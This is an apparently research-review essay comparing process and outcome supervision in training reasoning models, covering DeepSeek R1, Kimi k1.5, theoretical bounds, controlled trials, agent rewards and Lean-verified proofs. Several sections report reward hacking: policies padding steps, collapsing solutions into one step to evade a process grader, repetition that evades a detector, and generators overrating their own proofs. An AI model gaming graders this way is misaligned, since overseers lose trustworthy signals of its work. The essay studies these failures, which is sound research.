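This objection applies to any learned grader, whether it scores reasoning steps or outcomes. DeepSeek avoided learned ORMs as well as PRMs for R1-Zero, whose advantage came from having a program that could check answers. For R1, DeepSeek also used a model that graded only the final response for helpfulness, and it saw reward hacking. As training continued, the scores from that model rose while R1's performance in programming competitions fell. DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

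DeepSeek's other failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, which divides a solution into parts and uses a value model to decide which to explore. The search helped when the value model was already trained, but DeepSeek couldn't get the search and the value model to improve each other over repeated rounds. Like the process reward model, tree search depended on reliable scores for unfinished reasoning.

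### How much R1's accuracy proves

R1's high mathematics scores show that outcome supervision in reinforcement learning can produce a strong reasoning model. The table compares R1 and R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built from the same base. CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, OpenAI's 500 test problems | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
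| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |

With a single attempt per problem, R1 scored 97.3% on the 500 problems where OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 solutions. DeepSeek-V3 already scored 90.2%, so most of that gap is unrelated to how either company supervised reasoning. Reasoning training can account for at most about seven points on these problems, which is still a substantial improvement, from 49 wrong answers in 500 to about 14.

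The gains on the two harder competitions are much larger and more informative, and they are unlikely to come from memorisation. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts that overlapped with its test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrased versions of older problems may remain. It therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after training, and R1 solved 75% of the problems.

These comparisons show how much the whole training recipe achieved. DeepSeek published no run with the same base model, questions and compute in which a PRM supplied the rewards, so we don't know how process supervision would have done. A run with a PRM might have scored lower, or it might have reached the same accuracy with fewer than five million solutions.

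DeepSeek also didn't report trace error, and its training questions gave the model many chances to reach the right answer for the wrong reason. About 22,000 of the roughly 80,000 reasoning questions were multiple-choice science problems with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the accuracy reward between one-eighth and one-quarter of the time. A high score on these questions is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a high score in mathematics, where the model has to produce a number or an expression.

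### A small cost for a readable trace

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by rewarding a property of the reasoning trace directly:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A trace with 180 English words out of 200 would get a language reward of 0.9 for an English question. DeepSeek added this reward to the others, so a correct solution written entirely in the question's language scored slightly higher than an equally correct one that mixed two languages.

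DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and performance on programming fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable output. This is a small alignment tax in the ordinary sense, since DeepSeek gave up some performance for reasoning that people could follow.

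The language reward is a much weaker constraint than process supervision. It counts words without checking whether any step is sound, so a misleading trace written entirely in English gets the full reward. A grader that rejected bad reasoning could lower accuracy more than the language reward does, or could raise it by discouraging mistakes.

DeepSeek's other measures for readability may have reduced performance more. Before the reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of example traces. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model had used their versions to rewrite more. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward raised the score to 74.0%, and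 later stages raised it to 79.8%.

R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO, finishing nine points behind, and it also scored four points lower on a test of graduate-level science. The two models differed in too many other ways to attribute these gaps to readability. But the gaps suggest that the small language-reward experiment may understate how much shaping R1's reasoning reduced its performance.

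R1's later stages also graded more than final answers. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only solutions it judged correct, sometimes with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. One example of the judge's instructions requires both the reasoning and the conclusion to agree with the reference. In the last stage, a safety model evaluated the whole response, including the reasoning trace. R1-Zero is therefore a cleaner test of outcome supervision than R1, which includes what DeepSeek added to make a product.

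### OpenAI's o1, Kimi k1.5 and the models of 2026

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had shown that long reasoning traces could greatly improve a model's performance. o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 and 96.4% on the 500 MATH problems, almost the same as R1. OpenAI disclosed little about its training, although team members said they had used reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. That description fits rewarding answers, steps, or both. Since OpenAI had built the best-known PRM a year earlier, o1's success isn't clear evidence for either kind of supervision.

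The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its approach to training Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, at about the same time as DeepSeek published its own. Moonshot also avoided PRMs, value models and Monte Carlo tree search, and its model scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on the MATH problems. Since two companies reached o1's level in mathematics without grading steps, R1's success is unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to DeepSeek's system. Moonshot later added a second round of reinforcement learning that favoured shorter responses, because long ones took more compute to generate. Responses became about 20% shorter on AIME and 10% shorter on the MATH problems.

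Reasoning models have since advanced far beyond school competition problems. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have published much less about their training rewards than DeepSeek did for R1. DeepSeek's openness was unusual even in 2025. It let outside scientists examine its models for the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*, in Science News, describes this as rare for an AI company.

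A high score from a model whose training method is undisclosed is weak evidence of how much performance is lost through process supervision. The developer may have used a process reward model (PRM), a language model that criticised the reasoning, or neither, and better pretraining or more compute could produce the same score. Even a developer known to avoid grading steps might do so because an answer key is convenient, not because grading steps reduces accuracy. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's decisions not to use PRMs are stronger evidence, since both companies had good reason to adopt them if they brought large and easy gains. To measure the loss, however, researchers have to train the same model both ways.

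## Direct comparisons since DeepSeek-R1: a theorem and controlled trials

A 2025 theorem puts an upper limit on how much more data outcome supervision can require than process supervision, and several teams have since trained the same small model on both kinds of reward. In these trials, step rewards usually raised accuracy by a few points when combined with a check on the final result. Step rewards alone could also raise accuracy but often led to padded or incoherent reasoning.

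### How much more data outcomes can require

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, the difference in how much data outcome and process supervision need is at most polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had expected outcome supervision to need exponentially more data as tasks get longer.

The learner has a fixed set of $N$ recorded attempts at a task, each with $H$ steps (the horizon). Every step has a true reward, and the rewards in each attempt add up to a total between 0 and 1. The learner sees the reward for each step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

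Their method turns outcome data into process data. It splits the attempts into two halves. On the first half, it searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and any algorithm for process supervision can take over from there. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the filled-in rewards misjudge a new policy $\pi$ by no more than

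$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is its average under the filled-in rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage, or how well the recorded attempts represent what the new policy would do:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h, a_h)}$$

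The numerator is the probability that the new policy reaches situation $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The denominator is the same probability for the policy that produced the data.

People feared an exponential gap because of a different ratio, which compares the probabilities of whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 independent forks. The recorded policy turned left or right at random, and the developer wants to evaluate a policy that always turns left. The new policy goes left twice as often at each fork, so $C = 2$. But the recorded policy had only one chance in $2^{20}$, or about a million, of going left all 20 times, so the ratio for the whole attempt is $2^{20}$. Because outcome labels apply to whole attempts, it seemed natural to expect this larger ratio to determine how much data outcome supervision needs.

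Errors might also cancel out. A learned reward function could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at a later one, and still match every recorded total. A new policy that took only the first of those steps would look better than it is.

The proof shows that cancellation does little damage in situations that are common in the data. Once an attempt reaches such a situation, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there. The errors before and after that point are therefore independent, so the variance of the total error is the sum of their variances. If the total error is always close to zero, both variances must be small. So if the learned function is 0.3 too high on one common route to this point, it is about 0.3 too high on every common route there and about 0.3 too low on every common route onwards. The errors therefore still cancel when a new policy passes through. Rare situations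 can break this pattern, but $C$ limits how much more often the new policy visits them than the old one did. Jia and colleagues apply this argument at every step, which introduces a polynomial factor in $H$ instead of an exponential one.

A polynomial factor can still greatly increase the amount of data needed. To keep the error in the formula constant, $N$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$. If attempts with ten steps require 1,000 records, attempts with 200 steps, roughly the length of R1's mathematical solutions, require 8,000 times as many, or eight million. R1-Zero's entire training run produced 5.3 million solutions. But $H^3$ is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave to future research whether the polynomial factors are necessary.

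The guarantee is also much weaker for language models than in the fork example. A language model's situation at each step is everything it has written so far, so once two solutions differ, they never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage therefore essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. In the example with 20 forks, $C$ rises from 2 to about a million. Process supervision depends on the same $C$ in the worst case, so the theorem still puts the two methods' data requirements close together, but it doesn't guarantee that either can learn from a realistic amount of data.

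The theorem counts recorded attempts, not the compute needed to fit a reward function or improve a policy. It also leaves out exploration, because it assumes a fixed dataset that already covers good behaviour. A policy in training has to find good solutions itself, and step rewards might help it find them sooner.

For safety, the most important assumption is that the recorded total is the sum of the true step rewards. An answer key doesn't record that sum. In the plumber's problem, for example, Solutions A and B have the same process reward but different outcome rewards. The theorem compares detailed and summarised versions of the same correct reward, so it doesn't cover tasks where the outcome measure rewards steps that an overseer would reject.

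### Progress as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical basis for progress rewards, which credit a step with the change in a model's chance of success. The general form of this quantity is the advantage function of a policy $\mu$:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

$V^{\mu}(s)$ is the expected reward from following policy $\mu$ from situation $s$, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ there and then following $\mu$. Jia and colleagues prove that for any $\mu$, good or bad, a policy that maximises the sum of the advantages $Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$ also maximises the original reward. When the advantages are estimates, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of steps.

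Suppose $\mu$ has a 50% chance of solving the plumber's problem from the start. That chance is 100% by the end of a correct written solution and 0% by the end of a wrong one. The changes along the way must therefore add up to 0.5 in a correct solution and −0.5 in a wrong one, regardless of any detours.

Adding up the chances of success themselves does not give this protection. A policy that restates the question three times, with the chance of success at 50% each time, earns an extra 1.5 under that rule and nothing under the advantage rule. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes the summed chances falls at least a third of a point short of the best achievable reward. The same problem applies to Math-Shepherd's soft labels if a trainer adds them up.

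*ViStep-RL* (2026) reports a similar difference for a 3-billion-parameter model that acts on visual input. Rewarding each step for the change in task progress led to a strict success rate of 25.8%. Rewarding each step for all progress so far led to 22.6%, because the agent was rewarded again for work it had already completed. That was lower than the 23.8% achieved with no progress reward.

Step rewards based on advantages may help a policy learn faster, but they lead to the same best policy as outcome supervision. This equivalence is good for accuracy but a drawback for safety, because that policy may include reward hacking.

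### A small model trained both ways

In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues at New York University published a direct comparison of process and outcome rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. All runs used GRPO with the same settings except for the reward. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in GSM8K's worked solutions.

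The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems. The other measures come from a sample of 45 problems, 15 at each of three difficulty levels. A trace counts as valid if its reasoning has no contradictions or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Average difference from reference length | Matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 steps | 79% |
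| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 steps | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 steps | 84% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 steps | 77% |

Process-only training gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning. Its measured step validity was lower than that of outcome-only training, and its traces were further from the reference length, although the paper's abstract states the opposite on both points. In the sample, 10 of the 45 process-only traces were valid, compared with 18 for outcome-only training and 27 for the mixture with 10% outcome reward. The difference between process-only and outcome-only training could be due to chance, but the larger difference between process-only training and the mixture is harder to attribute to chance.

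The reward probably explains much of this. It compares only the calculations, so a model can contradict itself in the surrounding words without lowering its reward. GPT-4o, which Palandye and colleagues used to classify errors, often found contradictions in the process-only traces, while the outcome-only model made more errors in arithmetic and derivation. Process-only training also produced a smaller share of matching steps than outcome-only training, which is harder to explain because that share is what process-only training rewarded. This result is a reason for caution about the small sample.

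The ten-point gap in accuracy is much larger than the test set's sampling error. But each result comes from a single training run, so another run with the same reward might differ by several points. For example, the mixture with 90% outcome reward did worse than outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but it could also be noise.

The process-trained models also got more information. Their reward used a full worked solution to every training problem, while the outcome reward used one number. Palandye and colleagues didn't test training the model to imitate those solutions, which would use the same data. The result also doesn't show that better credit assignment helped, because the process reward formula gives a single number for the whole solution. Partial credit is a more likely explanation, since it can separate better attempts from worse ones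 even when all five attempts at a problem are wrong.

### Why adding up step scores invites padding

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more steps that score above zero. Suppose a PRM scores sound steps at 0.9 and mistakes at 0.1. A correct four-step solution to the plumber's problem totals 3.6, while a wrong solution with one mistake, three sound steps and four harmless restatements of the hourly rate totals 6.4.

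Taking the average reduces the advantage of padding but also lowers the penalty for a mistake. The padded solution averages 0.8, close to the correct solution's 0.9, and more padding would bring it closer. Taking the minimum gives 0.9 for the correct solution and 0.1 for the wrong one, however long it is.

Cheng and colleagues built their credit rule on the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $K$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

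$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_K) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

They illustrate the difference with a solution from one of their training runs. The problem was to rotate a complex number around a point, and the policy wrote three introductory steps and six solution steps before reaching a wrong answer. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

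| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (introduction) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (introduction) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (introduction) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, the update makes the introductory steps more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. After enough of these updates, the policy learns to introduce problems without solving them, which is how the summed version collapsed. Under the minimum, the update doesn't make any step in the failed solution more likely.

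In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the rule, which multiplies each score by a weight that rises steeply as the score falls:

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t$$

They then add up these adjusted scores as usual, so the rest of the training code can stay the same. With $T = 0.1$, the value they used in training, the first five steps above get about −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

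The rule prevents padding by giving up some of the detail that makes process supervision attractive. Steps 1 to 4 have high scores, but the rule penalises them as much as the mistakes that follow, just as an outcome reward would. In a purer design, a step's credit would depend on its own score alone, but this rule still penalises each step for what comes after it.

Policies also learned to exploit the PRM in ways unrelated to padding. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues compared each solution with the average step score of the other solutions in its group, which penalised solutions with more steps. The policy learned to write each solution as one very long step, so the PRM could no longer grade the reasoning in parts. In another run, they doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the answer check. At training step 361, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that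 the answer check accepted, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The PRM's training data contained no such repetition. When the researchers withheld the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate*, a method from the University of Maryland published in May 2026, limits these risks by using the PRM only where answer checks provide no signal. The policy generates eight solutions to each problem. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only the answer check, as in ordinary GRPO. If all eight are wrong, a PRM scores their steps. To calculate each step's credit, the method adds the step's score to the scores of all later steps, subtracts the group's average for these sums, and divides by their standard deviation.

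Groups with no correct solution are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set. After one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

The researchers trained this model with several combinations of answer checks and PRM scores. The table shows its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

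| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| One PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, on all problems | 21.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, only when all answers are wrong (*VeriGate*) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups made a much larger difference than choosing between step scores and a whole-solution score. Within those groups, it also helped to credit each step with the scores of later steps as well as its own. Average accuracy was 25.3% without the later scores.

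The gain over outcome supervision is modest. *VeriGate* beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points and the corrected version by 1.2. Most of the 3.0 points came from one benchmark, the AMC competition, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. The abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are average relative gains across benchmarks, so an increase from two to three correct answers on AIME's 30 problems counts as 50%.

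The extra accuracy also takes more compute, because the PRM has 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the smaller policy. Using the PRM only for failed groups saves some of that compute.

Replacing the answer check with the PRM clearly led to reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on whole-solution PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but 0.03 on a different one, Math-Shepherd's. With *VeriGate*, the scores were 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the higher score on the training PRM reflected flaws in the PRM's scoring, not better mathematics. Wrong solutions with high PRM scores also tended to have more words and steps than those with low scores.

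*VeriGate* doesn't remove the incentive to pad solutions. It proves that a policy gains nothing by raising every credit in a group by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same factor, but padding one solution changes credits unevenly. Take two wrong solutions whose steps all score 0.9, one with four steps and one with eight. The average credit across all twelve steps is 3.45. Five steps of the longer solution are above that average and only one step of the shorter solution is, so training favours the longer one. The answer check limits this effect, because the PRM loses its influence once any of the eight solutions is correct.

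### Rewards for each turn of an agent's work

Final rewards are sparsest for AI agents, which act over many turns by searching, running programs or editing files. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent repairing a software project may take tens to hundreds of steps before a set of tests passes or fails. That single result gives little indication of which steps mattered. Process supervision should therefore have its largest advantage with agents, but the measured gains are mostly small, and most of the tasks tested are much shorter.

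Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in at most four turns. A 120-billion-parameter language model judged each turn. They compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding both the final answer and each turn. They also tried training on each turn as an independent example. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the reference, averaged over seven sets of questions.

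| Reward | Training on whole attempts | Training on separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| Each turn and final answer | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Turn rewards added 1.5 points on whole attempts. They also made training more stable and raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 89.5% to 99.9%. However, a judge about 17 times the size of the policy had to read every turn.

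The results for separate turns are more worrying for process supervision as a safety method, because this setup is close to the purer design. With turn rewards, accuracy was 15 points lower than when the same rewards applied to whole attempts. The agent often earned high scores from the judge and then gave the wrong final answer. Splitting the attempts caused much of the loss, since it lowered accuracy by almost 10 points even when only the final answer counted. The experiment suggests that crediting turns separately can reduce accuracy, but it tested only one simple way of doing so.

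Adapting GRPO to turn rewards can also require many more attempts. To compare actions from the same situation, Wei and colleagues sample a new group at every turn, which requires $G^{K-1}$ attempts for $K$ turns and groups of size $G$. With groups of eight, that is 512 attempts for four turns and about 134 million for ten. They used this method only for two-turn tasks. PPO avoids the exponential growth in attempts by training a value model, which takes more memory.

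*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks. Its judge scores each action based on its immediate effect, such as an error message or a change on the screen, and training adds this score to the final reward. For a model solving AIME problems with software tools, the combined reward raised accuracy from 19% to 25%, a gain of about two of the 30 problems. For an agent operating a graphical interface for up to 30 steps, success on tasks it had trained on rose from 31% to 33%. The researchers note that running the judge requires additional computing resources.

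Cheaper step rewards can also help. *AttnSR* (2026) divides extra reward among an agent's steps using attention weights, which indicate how strongly a language model draws on each part of the text. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate was 91.2% with ordinary PPO, 92.3% with a simple rule that gave later steps more reward, and 97.1% with the attention-based rewards. Neither method of rewarding steps assesses whether a step was a good idea, so the gains are not evidence for basing rewards on an overseer's approval.

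Judges can also become less reliable as an attempt gets longer. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) used a language model with a list of criteria to score unfinished attempts at 500 software repairs. The average score rose from 0.43 after ten steps to 0.85 after 100, although these attempts had the same eventual success rate throughout. If training rewarded those scores directly, an agent could increase its reward just by taking more steps.

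Han and colleagues guard against this by scoring the whole attempt once and always ranking success above failure. Their judge gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for qualities such as editing the right files and avoiding repeated tests. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failed attempts earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so no amount of tidy work can make up for a failed test. The same rule means that an attempt which passes the tests by unacceptable means still outranks every honest failure. Studies of agents rarely measure how often this happens, because they mostly report whether the agent completed the task, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes.

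## Mathematical proofs, where the steps are the result

Outcome supervision needs a result that someone can check separately from the work, and a proof has none. For example, a task might ask for a proof that $2t \le t^2 + 1$ for every real number $t$. The task states the conclusion, so even an unsound attempt can end with the correct last line, and a grader who read only that line would have to pass the attempt. A proof is correct only if each step follows from the ones before it, so the reward has to depend on the steps.

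Training on final answers doesn't reliably teach a model to write valid proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that models trained this way had mastered answer-based competitions such as AIME but frequently wrote invalid proofs. When judging proofs, the models often accepted ones with obvious flaws.

### A grader for proofs, and a check on the grader

DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, ten months after R1. DeepSeek first trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs. It collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a random sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

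Without using a reference solution, the verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score $s'$. Its reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score, provided that it follows the required format.

This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on its criticisms. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof a 0 and citing an error that isn't there, much as a model can reach the right answer to a word problem through a wrong step. So experts also graded a set of the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the cited errors are real and justify the score. Adding its judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. That quality was measured by the meta-verifier, so the improvement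 may be smaller than it looks.

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as a reward. When asked to assess its own work, the generator tended to call it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore required each response to contain a proof and a self-assessment, and rewarded correctly formatted responses with

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m$$

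Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for that self-assessment. The table shows the case where $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof does better to report that, but it does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its attempt before answering.

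Expert grading became slower as the proofs got harder and their errors subtler, so DeepSeek automated it. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the analyses that report a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders completely, and DeepSeek reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Unlike rollout labels, these labels need no answer key. DeepSeek doesn't report how many proofs and critiques the experts graded, so the cost of their grading is unknown.

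Experts also graded the finished model's best proofs from three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. Both are gold-medal results. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

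These results took a great deal of computation. For each of the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then wrote 512 revised proofs per round until one passed all 64 of its checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds.

DeepSeek had abandoned process reward models for R1 partly because it expected reward hacking from any learned judge of reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that training against such a judge can work if the developer keeps retraining it on proofs that are hard for it to grade. The method is only partly process supervision, because the verifier gives the whole proof one score, so training doesn't credit good and bad steps separately. The verifier also grades only the finished proof, not the exploratory reasoning the model writes first.

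### When one verdict checks every step

A proof assistant removes the need for a learned judge. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, a proof is a series of formal commands called tactics, and a program checks each of them against the rules of logic. Here is a three-line proof of the inequality above, shortened from an example in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

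| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `have h1 : (t - 1)^2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` | A square is never negative. |
| `have h2 : (t - 1)^2 = t^2 - 2*t + 1 := by ring` | Expand the square. |
| `linarith [h1, h2]` | So $t^2 - 2t + 1 \ge 0$, which rearranges to $2t \le t^2 + 1$. |

If the second line expanded the square as $t^2 - t + 1$, the `ring` command would fail and Lean would reject the whole proof, even though the theorem is true. In the plumber's problem, by contrast, multiplying the hours instead of adding them still gave 155 euros and earned full credit.

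Let $v_k$ be 1 if line $k$ is valid and 0 if not, and let $c$ be 1 if the lines together finish the proof. The outcome reward for a proof with $K$ lines is then

$$R_{\text{out}} = c \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

A proof therefore earns the single reward for acceptance only if every step has been checked and found valid, so process and outcome supervision approve exactly the same proofs. Trace error is zero without anyone paying for step labels.

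This guarantee covers only what Lean checks. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, so a trainer must reject proofs that use it. Lean also cannot check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. A human overseer might also mark down a line that is valid but useless.

The two kinds of supervision still differ in what a model can learn from failed proofs, because Lean also reports which line failed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) added this information to GRPO. Every line of an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, valid lines before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty line and all later ones score −0.1. Training subtracts the share of attempts that succeeded from each line's score, then adds the result to the usual outcome advantage at the line's first token. If a quarter of the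 attempts succeed, the added credit is 0.75 for lines of accepted proofs, −0.30 for valid lines of rejected ones and −0.35 from the first error on. If every attempt fails, the line scores provide the only signal.

Kim and Yun tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The model solved 56.7% before this training, 57.9% after training on acceptance alone and 59.2% after training on both signals. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the figure was about 19% in all three cases. The gain is small, but using both signals adds little work because Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

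### Using Lean to label ordinary prose

Most mathematical arguments are written in ordinary language, and translating them into a formal language is difficult. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, had language models translate finished solutions into Coq, another proof assistant. This method correctly classified only 2% to 7% of the solutions as right or wrong. A looser formal language, combined with a language model and calculation tools, raised this to between 92% and 96%. But most of the solutions were right, so accepting all of them would have scored 79% to 90%.

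In LeanPRM, a Claude model writes each proof step as both a sentence and a line of Lean, without access to Lean's output, so no finished text has to be translated. Lean checks the lines in order. Sentences before the first failure get the label "correct", and the sentence at the failure and all later ones get "incorrect". A second model call determines whether the failure is in the mathematics or only in the code, and may repair the code once. The labelled sentences are used to train a verifier that takes only ordinary language as input.

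Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorems and obtained 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels, none of which came from people. They made two model calls per theorem, or roughly 3.3 for each proof they kept, plus the time to run Lean. At 30 seconds per label, people would need about 1,270 hours to produce as many labels, and probably longer for proofs this difficult.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these labels and another copy on OpenAI's human labels from PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, which they prompted to judge the steps without training it for the task. Each benchmark uses its own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

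| Benchmark | Before training | PRM800K labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

The verifier trained on Lean labels did better than the one trained on PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same source as the Lean training data, so the other results are better evidence. The PRM800K verifier may have done better on ProcessBench because the two datasets have similar problems and define errors in a similar way. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of the kind of text, since PRM800K consists of short solutions and LeanPRM of proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 beat both small verifiers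 on every benchmark, which suggests that a developer with access to a strong model may not need a special dataset, though a small verifier is cheaper to run.

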